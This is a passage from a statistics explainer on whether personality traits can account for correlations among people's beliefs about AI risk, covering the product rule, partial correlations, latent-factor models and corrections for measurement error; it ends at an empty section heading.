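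Ratings by acquaintances suit openness better, because no puzzle measures curiosity or imagination. Inventories such as the NEO have a version in which a friend or relative answers the same questions about the person. Acquaintances have less reason to flatter, and their habits in using a rating scale are unrelated to how the person answers the crux questions. But much of a person's curiosity and imagination is private, so acquaintances miss it. A sister or an old school friend who has never discussed AI with the person would be a better judge than a colleague who has heard them describe AI ending the world, since the colleague may rate them as highly imaginative for that reason alone.

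## How much of a correlation a trait can account for

Suppose pessimism about alignment (crux A) and pessimism about the off switch (crux B) correlate at 0.5, and some trait T correlates with both. How much of the 0.5 the trait can account for depends on three correlations: r(AB), between the two cruxes; r(AT), between crux A and the trait; and r(BT), between crux B and the trait. The calculations below assume trait scores have no random error. Random error in real scores usually makes a trait look less important than it is, so a researcher also has to correct for reliability.

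### The product rule

If the trait is the only link between the two cruxes, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the trait:

r(AB) = r(AT) × r(BT)

The reason is easiest to see in standard scores. A person's standard score is how far they are above or below the average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are). The correlation between two measures is what you get by multiplying each person's two standard scores and averaging the results over everyone.

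Suppose the trait correlates at 0.2 with each of two cruxes, A and B. Someone two standard deviations above average on the trait will then tend to be 0.4 standard deviations above average on each crux. Other causes, such as reading or work experience, account for the rest of that person's answers. If the trait is the only link between the cruxes, the other causes of A are unrelated to the other causes of B, and their products cancel out over many people. The correlation between the cruxes is then the average of (0.2 × trait score) × (0.2 × trait score), with trait scores in standard deviations from the mean. The average squared standard score is always 1, so the correlation is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

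In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out a general way to calculate the correlation between two variables from the causal effects that connect them. As Pearl (2013) explains in *Linear Models*, a researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each route between the two variables, and adds up the products. A route doesn't count if two arrows on it point at the same variable. For example, talent and luck both help an actor become famous, but that doesn't make talented people more likely to be lucky.

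Correlations with personality traits are usually small, so the product of two of them is very small. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses. The median was 0.19, a quarter were above 0.29, and fewer than 3% were as large as 0.50. If a trait correlates at 0.19 with each of two cruxes, it produces a correlation of only about 0.04 between them. At 0.29 with each, it produces 0.08. A trait can therefore have a respectable influence on every crux and still produce only weak correlations among them.

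Technology optimism presumably lowers pessimism about both alignment and the off switch. Because the product of two negative correlations is positive, optimism would make the two kinds of pessimism correlate positively.

The rule applies only to linear relations. If openness makes both utopia and disaster more believable, it could strongly influence beliefs about AI and still have a near-zero correlation with pessimism, which would make the product near zero too.

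### The share accounted for and the remaining correlation

The share accounted for is the product divided by the correlation between the cruxes:

share accounted for = r(AT) × r(BT) ÷ r(AB)

With trait correlations of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 between the cruxes, the share is 0.04 ÷ 0.5, or 8%.

The remaining correlation is what statisticians call the partial correlation. To calculate it, a researcher predicts each crux answer from the trait, subtracts the prediction from the real answer, and correlates the two sets of leftovers. A formula gives the same result:

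remaining correlation = (r(AB) − r(AT) × r(BT)) ÷ √((1 − r(AT)²) × (1 − r(BT)²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46 and the denominator is 0.96, so the remaining correlation is 0.48. This table repeats the calculation for other traits, keeping the correlation between the cruxes at 0.5.

| Trait's correlation with each crux | Product | Share accounted for | Remaining correlation |
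|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 18% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 72% | 0.22 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.00 |

A single trait would need a correlation of about 0.71 with each crux to account for all of the correlation between the cruxes. Accounting for half of it would still take a correlation of 0.5 with each crux, and correlations that large are rare in personality research.

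The fall from 0.5 to 0.48 is only 4% of the original correlation, although the trait accounts for 8% of it. Dividing the fall by the original correlation therefore gives only an approximate share. The difference comes from the formula's denominator. After the trait's part of each answer is removed, what remains varies less than the original answers did, so any link between the remaining parts is larger relative to that variation.

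This rescaling can make the remaining correlation misleading. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.15 with one crux and 0.6 with the other. The product is 0.09, the same as for two correlations of 0.3, so the share accounted for is again 18%. But the remaining correlation is 0.52, higher than the original 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the remaining correlation would conclude that the trait explains nothing. *konfound*, a paper on the statistical program of that name, notes that for a given product the correlation changes most when the two trait correlations are equal. A study should therefore report all three correlations, so readers can calculate both the share accounted for and the remaining correlation.

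The share also depends on how strongly the cruxes correlate with each other, so personality can explain loose clusters more easily than tight ones. Field linked two survey statements if they correlated at 0.25 or more. For a pair at 0.25, a trait that correlates at 0.2 with each statement would account for 16% of the correlation, and a trait that correlates at 0.5 with each would account for all of it.

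Researchers in other fields use the same product to judge whether an unmeasured variable could overturn a result. Frank, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of causal inferences*, call it the variable's "impact" and trace it to the 1930s. In one of their examples, a study found that children who repeat kindergarten do worse at school afterwards. To change that conclusion, an unmeasured variable such as motivation would have to correlate at 0.36 with both repeating the year and later achievement. A large correlation with only one of them would not be enough, because each correlation matters in proportion to the size of the other. Similarly, a trait that strongly influences one crux but barely affects another can't explain why people's answers to the two are correlated.

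### Several traits at once

A trait test will usually include several traits, and their contributions can add up. If the traits are uncorrelated, the total is the sum of the products. Five such traits, each with a correlation of 0.2 with both cruxes, would together account for 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. That is 40% of a correlation of 0.5, and controlling for the traits would leave a correlation of 0.38.

Correlations of this size are realistic for beliefs and feelings about AI. *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance*, a meta-analysis of studies of university students, reports correlations between the Big Five traits and technology acceptance that range in size from 0.14 to 0.31 and average about 0.22. These figures are only a rough guide, because accepting a writing tool is different from expecting a catastrophe.

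The traits in a real study overlap. People who enjoy effortful thinking, for example, also tend to be more open-minded, and simple addition would count what the two traits have in common twice. The general formula prevents this:

correlation accounted for = **a**′ **R**⁻¹ **b**

Here **a** is the list of the traits' correlations with crux A, **b** is the list of their correlations with crux B, and **R** is the table of correlations among the traits themselves. The prime turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication works, and **R**⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of the table, which does the job of division and removes the double counting. If there are k traits, each correlates at r with both cruxes, and every pair of traits correlates at c, the formula reduces to:

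correlation accounted for = k × r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With five traits, r = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the result is 0.20 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.09. The overlap between traits reduces the share of the correlation they account for from 40% to 18%. Ten traits of the same kind would account for only 0.11, and no number of them could account for more than about 0.13 (0.04 ÷ 0.3). A long personality questionnaire may therefore explain little more than a short one, unless the added questions measure something new.

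There is also an upper bound that a researcher can calculate without the full formula. R² is the fraction of the variation in an answer that a set of traits jointly explains. The correlation accounted for can't exceed the square root of the product of the two R² values:

correlation accounted for ≤ √(R² for crux A × R² for crux B)

The bound comes from using the traits to predict each respondent's answers to the two cruxes. When the answers are standardized, the standard deviation of the predictions for each crux is the square root of its R². The correlation the traits account for is the product of these two standard deviations and the correlation between the two sets of predictions. That last correlation can't be more than 1, so the traits can account for a correlation no larger than the product of the two standard deviations.

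*Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports that six personality traits, together with age, sex, level of study and discipline, explained 12.6% of the variation in attitudes to generative AI among 864 students. If traits explained 12.6% of the variation in each of two cruxes, they could account for a correlation of at most 0.126 between the cruxes, about a quarter of 0.5. If they explained 12.6% of one crux but only 2% of the other, the limit would be 0.05, or a tenth of 0.5.

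Traits reach the upper bound only if the same combination of them predicts both cruxes. Suppose openness predicts only whether people think AIs will have goals, technology optimism predicts only whether they trust the off switch, and the two traits are uncorrelated. The traits could then explain an eighth of the variation in each answer but none of the correlation between the answers. A study that reports only how well personality predicts each belief about AI can therefore set a limit on how much of the correlation a shared disposition explains, but it can't confirm that explanation.

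### When the correlation rises

If a trait pushes two cruxes in opposite directions, controlling for it makes their correlation stronger. This is called suppression because the trait was hiding part of the correlation.

Technology optimism could have this effect, since an optimist may expect powerful AI soon but expect alignment to be easy. Suppose optimism correlates at 0.3 with expecting powerful AI soon and at −0.2 with expecting alignment to be hard, while the two expectations correlate with each other at 0.5. The product of optimism's two correlations is −0.06, so the share it accounts for is −12%. Among people who are equally optimistic about technology, the correlation between the two expectations rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.93, or 0.60. Something other than optimism must therefore produce the positive correlation, and its effect must be large enough to outweigh optimism's negative contribution.

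The contributions of different traits can also cancel out. If neuroticism contributed 0.06 to this correlation and optimism contributed −0.06, and the two traits were unrelated, together they would account for none of it. A researcher who reported only the total would wrongly conclude that neither trait mattered. Averaging over many pairs of cruxes can hide contributions in the same way.

Suppression also lets a researcher get a desired result by trying different control variables until a weak correlation becomes significant. Lenz and Sahn, in *Assessing Bias from the (Mis)Use of Covariates*, found that 30–40% of observational articles in a leading political science journal had statistically significant results only because control variables had increased the effect. None of those articles justified the increase. In a trait test, a researcher who favors belief-to-belief inference might similarly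 prefer the traits that leave the highest remaining correlation. Stating in advance which way each trait should shift views on each crux would make this harder.

### Three causal patterns

The product rule describes what happens if the trait separately influences both cruxes. Other arrangements can also produce correlations between a trait and each of two cruxes:

- Common cause: the trait influences A, and it separately influences B.
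- Chain: the trait influences A, and people infer B from A.
- Group: membership of a group influences the trait, which then influences both A and B.

Suppose again that r(AT) = 0.2 and r(AB) = 0.5. If the trait were a common cause that fully explained the correlation between A and B, 0.5 would equal 0.2 × r(BT), so r(BT) would have to be 2.5. No correlation can exceed 1, so the trait can't be the only link between A and B.

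In the chain, the trait reaches B only through A, so Wright's rule gives r(BT) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Renske would fit this pattern if her temperament directly shaped only her view on whether AIs will have goals. If people inferred a third belief from B just as strongly, its correlation with the trait would be 0.05. Trait correlations that shrink like this from one belief to the next would be a sign of inference. But random error in the answers can also lower correlations, and the pattern would be hard to see in a small sample. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.19, too large to tell 0.10 from 0.20. With 1,000 respondents, it would be about ±0.06.

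The chain also shows how the share accounted for can mislead. The whole correlation between A and B comes from inference, but with r(AT) = 0.2 and r(BT) = 0.10, the share is still 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 4%. In a chain, the share always equals r(AT)², so if the trait correlated at 0.7 with A, the share would be 49%. A researcher might then conclude that personality explains half of the belief cluster when people were reasoning from one belief to the other.

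A regression slope can help here. The slope is how many standard deviations B rises, on average, when A rises by one. Before controlling for anything, it equals the correlation, 0.5. After controlling for the trait, it is:

(r(AB) − r(AT) × r(BT)) ÷ (1 − r(AT)²)

For the chain, the slope of B on A after adjusting for the trait is 0.48 ÷ 0.96, which is still 0.5. It is also 0.5 with a trait correlation of 0.7 (0.255 ÷ 0.51). If the trait were a common cause of A and B and the only link between them, the slope would fall to zero. Pearl derives the same unchanged slope for a variable that A influences, so an unchanged slope doesn't show whether the trait influences A or A influences the trait. People might also infer A from B, in which case the slope of A on B would stay the same instead, so a researcher should calculate both slopes.

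The trait is more likely to affect B both directly and through A than through A alone. Suppose people infer B from A, and r(BT) is 0.20 instead of 0.10. The trait must then also affect B directly. The effects that fit all three correlations are 0.20 from the trait to A, 0.48 from A to B, and about 0.10 directly from the trait to B. As a common cause, the trait then accounts for only 0.20 × 0.10, or about 0.02, of the correlation between A and B. That is 4% of the total, half the 8% that the product rule gives, because half of the trait's correlation with B comes through A. If people do infer one crux from the other, the product rule overestimates how much a shared disposition contributes.

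The trait is truly a mediator only in the group pattern. Open-minded people might join a community that discusses AI risk, but the community might also make its members more open-minded, which might then shape their views on AI. If membership correlated at 0.5 with the trait and the trait at 0.2 with each crux, membership should correlate at only 0.10 with each crux. Controlling for the trait should remove that correlation completely.

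Field's results suggest that a trait can account for at most a small part of the difference between professions. Safety researchers' and academics' average ratings of the off-switch statement differed by 1.64 points. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2, so the gap is at least 0.8 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of a trait shifts the answer by 0.2 standard deviations, the two groups would have to differ on the trait by at least four standard deviations to produce that gap. That is about twice the difference in average height between men and women. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the averages are rough, but even half that gap would require an implausibly large difference in personality.

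### Why the same numbers fit mediation and confounding

In 2000 the psychologists David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood showed that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. A confounder is a third variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A researcher who thinks that belief A changes people's temperament, which then changes belief B, would treat the trait as a mediator and calculate the indirect effect. This is the slope of the trait on A multiplied by the slope of B on the trait while controlling for A. If the trait correlates at 0.2 with each belief and r(AB) = 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.104, or 0.021.

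Another researcher, who thinks that temperament influences both beliefs, treats the trait as a confounder and calculates how much it inflates the slope of B on A. Controlling for the trait lowers the slope from 0.500 to 0.479, a difference of 0.021. The two researchers' results agree in every data set because their calculations are algebraically equivalent in linear regression. If the difference is negative, controlling for the trait raises the slope, and the difference measures suppression.

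A researcher therefore needs other evidence to determine the direction of causation, such as which variable came first or what happened when an experimenter changed one of them.

### One factor behind many cruxes

Five cruxes form ten pairs, and ten separate shares are awkward to interpret. A common alternative is to assume that a single unobserved variable, or latent factor, lies behind all the answers. For AI beliefs it might be general pessimism about AI. The researcher estimates the factor from the pattern of correlations among the cruxes and then checks how well the traits predict it. Statisticians call this a MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* sets out its two equations, which for AI beliefs would be:

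general pessimism = weighted sum of the traits + everything else that affects it

answer to each crux = loading × general pessimism + whatever is particular to that crux

A loading is the strength of the link between the factor and one crux. If all the loadings are 0.71, every pair of cruxes correlates at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. A trait that correlates at 0.28 with the factor then correlates at 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.2 with each crux. The trait explains 0.28², or 8%, of the variation in the factor, the same 8% that the product rule gave for a single pair. Under the model, the R² for the factor equals the share of the correlation that the trait accounts for in every pair, because the loadings cancel out. A single R² can therefore replace separate figures for the ten pairs.

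This approach relies on the strong assumption that the traits affect the cruxes only through the factor. A trait's correlation with each crux must then be proportional to that crux's loading. If the loading for alignment is 0.8 and the loading for timing is 0.4, openness must correlate twice as strongly with the alignment crux as with the timing crux. Technology optimism may well break this rule, because it could affect the two cruxes in opposite directions.

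VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) turned this requirement into a test in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*. They applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Psychologists had long treated the scale's five items as measures of one thing because people's answers to them agree closely. In an American study of older adults, people in the top third on the scale were 26% less likely to die over the next four years than people in the bottom third. When the study's researchers examined the items separately, four were associated with a 15–28% lower risk of death. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had practically no association (2%).

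If a single underlying satisfaction were responsible, all five items should have been associated with survival in proportion to their loadings. With data from 12,135 people, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt found a mismatch so large that chance would produce it about once in 90 billion tries. They also rejected the assumption using a second version of the test, which doesn't rely on estimates of the loadings. They conclude only that researchers can't treat the items as interchangeable when studying causes and effects, not that the scale is bad. Similarly, crux answers that fit a single factor very well might still relate differently to openness.

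Passing the test would not settle which explanation is right, either. Suppose people form a view on whether AIs will have goals and infer their other four answers from it, so that each answer correlates with that view at 0.7. The four inferred beliefs will correlate with each other at 0.49, and a single factor will fit all five perfectly, with the belief about goals as the factor. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with that belief, it will correlate at 0.14 with each of the others, exactly in proportion to the loadings. The belief-to-belief explanation therefore passes the test as easily as the shared-disposition one. A good fit shows that the cruxes have something in common, which could be a temperament or a premise.

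When the assumption fails, a researcher can add a direct arrow from a trait to a particular crux. *A multiple indicators multiple causes model of late-life depression*, a study of older people in Latin America, needed ten such arrows. Nine allowed for differences between countries in how people answered particular questions, and the tenth allowed for men being more likely than women to report irritability. All ten effects were small, so the single factor was still a reasonable summary. In a study of AI beliefs, an arrow from technology optimism to the timing crux would be an obvious candidate.

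However, a researcher can't add a direct arrow from a trait to every crux. With five cruxes, there are five correlations between the trait and the cruxes to explain, but the model would contain six unknown strengths, five for the direct arrows and one for the route through the factor. Many combinations of strengths would fit equally well, so the researcher has to rule out at least one arrow for reasons other than fit.

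The basic model also assumes that the traits are measured without error. *Comparing multiple statistical software for multiple-indicator, multiple-cause modeling* points this out for demographic variables, which are usually used in place of traits. The assumption is nearly true for age, but a score on seven puzzles has appreciable measurement error.

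## What noisy trait measures do to the result

Random error in a trait measure can make a complete explanation look like a partial one. Suppose a single trait is the only link between pessimism about alignment and pessimism about the off switch, and people's true trait scores, which no test records exactly, correlate at 0.7 with each belief. The two beliefs then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a researcher could control for the true scores, no correlation would remain.

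In practice, the researcher might measure the trait with a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.6. Its scores correlate at only 0.54 with each crux, so the measured trait accounts for about 0.29 of the 0.49 correlation between the cruxes. After controlling for the measured trait, the cruxes still correlate at 0.28. The researcher could easily conclude that personality explains 60% of the original correlation and that people inferring one belief from the other explains the rest, even though nobody in this example makes that inference.

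As with the café owner's imprecise thermometer, the leftover correlation appears because people with the same score can still differ on the trait itself.

### The reliability rule

The correlation between measured and true scores is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.77 for a reliability of 0.6. The random error is unrelated to the cruxes, so it only lowers the trait's correlation with each of them, from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.54.

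The share accounted for is r(AT) × r(BT) ÷ r(AB). The trait appears in two of these correlations, and noise multiplies each of them by the square root of the reliability. Their product is therefore multiplied by the reliability itself. The correlation between the cruxes doesn't involve the trait, so it stays the same. This gives a simple rule:

observed share = true share × reliability

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a matching formula for the remaining correlation in 1965, which Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, reproduce. If r(AT) and r(BT) are the correlations with the true trait, it is:

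remaining correlation = (r(AB) − reliability × r(AT) × r(BT)) ÷ √((1 − reliability × r(AT)²) × (1 − reliability × r(BT)²))

This table applies both formulas to the example, in which the true share is 100%.

| Reliability of the trait measure | Correlation accounted for | Observed share | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 80% | 0.16 |
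| 0.6 | 0.29 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.37 |

Random error in the crux answers doesn't change the share of the correlation that the trait explains. If each crux has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between the cruxes halves, from 0.49 to 0.245. The product of the two trait correlations also halves, from 0.294 to 0.147, so the share is still 60%. But the remaining correlation falls from 0.28 to 0.11, and a researcher who looked only at that figure might think the trait explained nearly all of the correlation.

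Noisy crux answers still make clusters look looser than they are. At a reliability of 0.5, for example, a correlation of 0.25 between two of Field's survey statements would correspond to 0.5 between the underlying opinions. Noisy answers also make the share less precise, because the researcher divides by a smaller number.

Error in the crux answers doesn't cancel out if the researcher treats the trait as a mediator and divides the indirect effect by the total effect. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which random error in the mediator led to underestimates of the mediated effect, while random error in the supposed cause led to overestimates. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of two cruxes, which correlate with each other at 0.5. The indirect effect is then about 4% of the total. If the answers to crux A have a reliability of only 0.5, this rises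 to 6%, because controlling for a noisy measure of belief A removes only part of that belief's influence, and some of the remainder is attributed to the trait.

When several traits overlap, noise usually reduces the result less than the reliability rule suggests. Five traits that correlate at 0.2 with both cruxes and at 0.3 with one another account for a correlation of 0.091 between the cruxes. If each measure has a reliability of 0.7, this falls to 0.076, a loss of 16% instead of the 30% the rule predicts, because overlapping traits partly serve as repeat measurements of each other. However, the analysis will tend to attribute some of a poorly measured trait's contribution to a well-measured one. Need for cognition could look more important than cognitive reflection only because its scale is more reliable.

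### Why larger samples make the error more certain

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather, to illustrate the problem. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should if heat is the only link.

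Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the recorded temperature with ratings of how hot the day felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, which is typical of a single questionnaire item. Controlling for them left a statistically significant correlation of 0.33, as if ice cream sales helped predict deaths even on equally hot days. This false positive appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs, although a significance test should give one only 5% of the time.

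They also calculated the false positive rate for combinations of sample size and correlation that are common in research. In each row of this table, a control variable fully explains the link between a predictor and an outcome. The second column gives the control's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome. The predictor and the control are measured with the same reliability.

| Sample size | True correlation with the control | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
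|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Here, a larger sample makes the result less trustworthy, contrary to what researchers usually expect. The noise in each person's trait score is the same however many people take part, so a larger sample shrinks the margin of error around the false leftover correlation but not the correlation itself. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with each of two cruxes and is the only reason the cruxes correlate. With a trait reliability of 0.6, the correlation left after controlling for the trait is about 0.04 instead of zero. A study of 111 people, the size of Field's survey, would find it statistically significant about 7% of the time, and a study of 10,000 people about 97% of the time. The table understates the effect of sample size, because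 its correlations get weaker as its samples get larger.

A correlation of 0.04 is too small to matter much, and a researcher who reports its size as well as its significance will mislead fewer people. But the false correlation that remains after controlling for a noisy measure can also be large. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 100 people, reliabilities of 0.4 and strong correlations with the control, the true remaining correlation was 0.01 and the average estimate was 0.22.

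Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common at moderate reliabilities, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, showed that this pattern depends on giving the predictor and the control the same reliability. Very noisy predictors correlate weakly with everything, so there is little left to detect. If only the control becomes noisier, more of the false correlation always remains, so a very noisy trait measure is not a safer control than a moderately noisy one.

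Improving the crux questions without improving the trait measures can make a false positive more likely. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated studies of 500 people in which a control correlated at 0.5 with both a predictor and an outcome and fully explained their link. When reliability was 0.8 for the predictor and outcome but only 0.4 for the control, about 78% of the studies gave a false positive. A researcher with ten spare minutes of survey time should probably use them to measure the traits better, since noise in the trait measures, unlike noise in the crux questions, biases the estimated share of the clustering that the traits explain.

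### Dividing by the reliability

The simplest correction divides the observed share by the reliability. If the observed share is 60% and the reliability is 0.6, the true share is 100%. To correct a single correlation between a trait and a crux, the researcher divides it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this method in 1904.

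The reliability is itself an estimate. If the observed share is 40% and the reliability is between 0.55 and 0.65, the corrected share could be anywhere from 62% to 73%, before allowing for sampling error in the share. Moss (2026) points out in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that the usual confidence interval for a corrected correlation leaves out this uncertainty. In one of his examples, self-esteem and perseverance correlated at 0.38 among 2,544 people, and the reliabilities came from separate studies of 260 and 152 people. The usual interval for the corrected correlation was 0.49 to 0.58, and Moss's was 0.47 to 0.59. The difference is small in this example, but it grows when the reliabilities used for a large survey come from small studies of noisy measures.

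Spearman's correction can fail completely when measures are very noisy. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, studied laboratory tasks that measure how well people suppress an automatic response. The random variation from one trial to the next was about eight times as large as the real variation between people. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the correction gave values from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the highest possible correlation. A researcher who replaces trait questionnaires with behavioral tasks to avoid self-flattering answers could have the same problem.

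Repeating the measurement reduces the noise. If one sitting of a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two sittings has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of three about 0.82, provided the errors are independent. Rouder and colleagues note that adding people can't replace adding trials, because many participants with few trials each give a precise estimate of the wrong value. But repetition works badly for some measures, such as the bat-and-ball problem, because someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents won't be tempted by 10 cents next time.

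### Modeling the true trait

A latent-variable model accounts for the noise as part of the analysis. The researcher enters the answers to individual items instead of a total score. The model treats what the items have in common as the trait and the rest as error, then estimates how the cruxes relate to the trait.

Westfall and Yarkoni tested this approach on 604 adults who had taken two personality inventories and reported how often they did things such as playing chess or yelling at strangers. Both inventories measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists consider the two versions of each trait essentially the same. The two versions often seemed to contribute separately to a behavior in ordinary regressions, as though they were different traits, but almost never did in latent-variable models. Separate effects of openness and need for cognition in an ordinary regression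 therefore don't prove that the two traits are distinct.

The model has to estimate the trait and its effects together. A common shortcut is to compute each person's trait score from the model and then analyze the scores as if they were exact, which brings the noise back. In an example with four items per trait from *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026), the scores had a reliability of 0.77 when the items were closely linked to the trait (loadings of 0.64 to 0.70), but only 0.45 when the links were weaker (loadings of 0.38 to 0.45).

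Controlling for test scores or answers can leave bias even when the test is very long. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, simulated a study of whether college raises income in which motivation, measured with 100 questions, influenced both. Controlling for the total score, a more refined score or all 100 answers separately left a bias of about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, which the joint model removed.

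Perrett and Kanopka also checked the method against an experiment in which volunteers said whether they preferred mathematics or vocabulary training and were then randomly assigned to one. The estimated benefit of the mathematics training in the experiment was 0.76. To imitate a study without random assignment, researchers kept only the people who had received their preferred training. Controlling for the total score on a 12-question mathematics pretest and other background variables gave an estimate of 1.24, while the joint model gave 0.73. The joint model's estimate is close to the experimental result, but this is only one data set, and the method relies on strong assumptions, such as linear relationships between the trait and everything it affects.

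Latent-variable models also need more people, because they treat noise as uncertainty about how much to adjust. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a control with strong links (0.7) to the other variables. To detect a true remaining correlation of 0.2 four times out of five, a study needed about 200 people if the control was measured perfectly, 400 if its reliability was 0.8 and 2,300 if its reliability was 0.4. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.1 at a reliability of 0.4 required tens of thousands of people. With links of 0.3, which are more typical of personality traits, about 300 people were enough to detect a remaining correlation of 0.2 even at a reliability of 0.4.

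### Reporting a range of reliabilities

A researcher who measures a trait with a single question can't estimate that question's reliability from one round of answers. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. In one example, they tested whether the trait honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use after controlling for five other traits. It did so only if the measures had a reliability of at least 0.78. The actual reliabilities averaged 0.74, so the evidence for a link was weak at best.

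For a single trait in a trait test, the calculation takes one line for each observed share.

| Observed share | True share if reliability is 0.5 | True share if reliability is 0.7 | True share if reliability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| 30% | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| 60% | 120% (impossible) | 86% | 67% |

Noise in a trait measure can make the trait appear to explain less of a correlation than it does. The trait can be the complete explanation only if the measure's reliability is as low as the share of the correlation the trait appears to explain. A trait that appears to explain 60% could explain all of it if the measure had a reliability of 0.6, which is plausible for a short scale. A trait that appears to explain 8% would need a measure with a reliability of 0.08, far below that of any scale in common use, so it can't plausibly be the complete explanation.

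### How a correction can overshoot

Dividing the observed share by a reliability estimate that is too low overstates the true share. Suppose the true share is 80% and the true reliability is 0.75, so the observed share is 60%. If the researcher believes the reliability is 0.6, the corrected share will be 100%, and the traits will seem to explain all of the clustering.

Using Cronbach's alpha can cause this error. *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021) describes alpha as a lower bound on reliability, although errors that several items share can push it too high. It is often too low for short scales with deliberately varied items. For example, a brief openness scale might ask about art, travel and abstract theories. Answers to these questions may correlate only weakly, even if each person would give the same answers a month later. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee,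 2025) suggests that test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from two sittings, may be better for such scales.

Using the wrong formula can also overcorrect for noise. Jerzak and Jessee used four factual questions about politics to predict how strongly 3,059 Americans saw voting as a duty. The uncorrected slope was 0.42. A standard method that uses half of the questions to correct for noise in the other half raised it to 1.14, while Jerzak and Jessee's own correction gave 0.62 and a joint model gave 0.67. The standard method overshot because it divides by the full reliability, but noise multiplies the slope of a standardized score by only the square root of the reliability. Dividing by the full reliability is correct for the share that a trait accounts for, because the trait appears in two correlations.

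Alpha can also overstate the reliability that matters here. A respondent's bad mood may make every answer on an optimism scale a little gloomier, so the items agree with one another for a temporary reason. Ellis (2021) argues in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* that a test's reliability depends on how one defines the true score. Mood is part of the true score if that score is the person's outlook today, but it is error if the score is a stable trait. The shared-disposition explanation is about stable traits, so a retest after a few weeks gives a more relevant estimate of reliability.

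High reliability doesn't mean that a scale measures the right thing. Zoh and colleagues compare a reproducible but inaccurate measure to a mismarked measuring tape, which gives the same wrong length every time. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* criticizes researchers who treat a high alpha as proof that a scale measures only one thing. A technology optimism scale could have an alpha of 0.9 because every item brings AI to mind. The correction would then worsen the bias from this content overlap, since dividing an inflated share by the reliability inflates it further. A correction for random error also can't separate reflection from numerical ability in a puzzle score, because both are stable parts of the score.

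All of these corrections assume that errors in the trait scores are unrelated to errors in the crux answers. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that related errors can raise or lower a correlation, not just pull it toward zero, and gives different correction formulas for different kinds of error.

For example, suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of two cruxes, which correlate with each other at 0.50, so the observed share is 8%. If respondents answer everything in one sitting and their mood that day adds 0.05 to all three correlations, the share rises to 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or 11%. Dividing by a reliability of 0.8 would then give 14% instead of the correct 10%. If the mood affected only the crux answers, it would raise only the correlation between the cruxes, and the share would be too low. Measuring the traits and the cruxes in separate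 sessions would keep a passing mood from affecting both, but a lasting habit, such as agreeing with every statement, could still do so.

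## Confounding, selection and the direction of cause

Even a perfectly measured trait can appear to explain a belief cluster without causing any of it. Suppose the café owner counts how many customers wear sunglasses each day. On days with more sunglasses, she sells more iced coffee and more people sit outside, so controlling for sunglasses shrinks the correlation between iced coffee sales and outdoor seating. But sunglasses are only a sign of sunny weather, which affects all three counts. A personality score could likewise be a sign of something else, and the formula would still give a share accounted for by the trait.

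### Confounders of traits and AI beliefs

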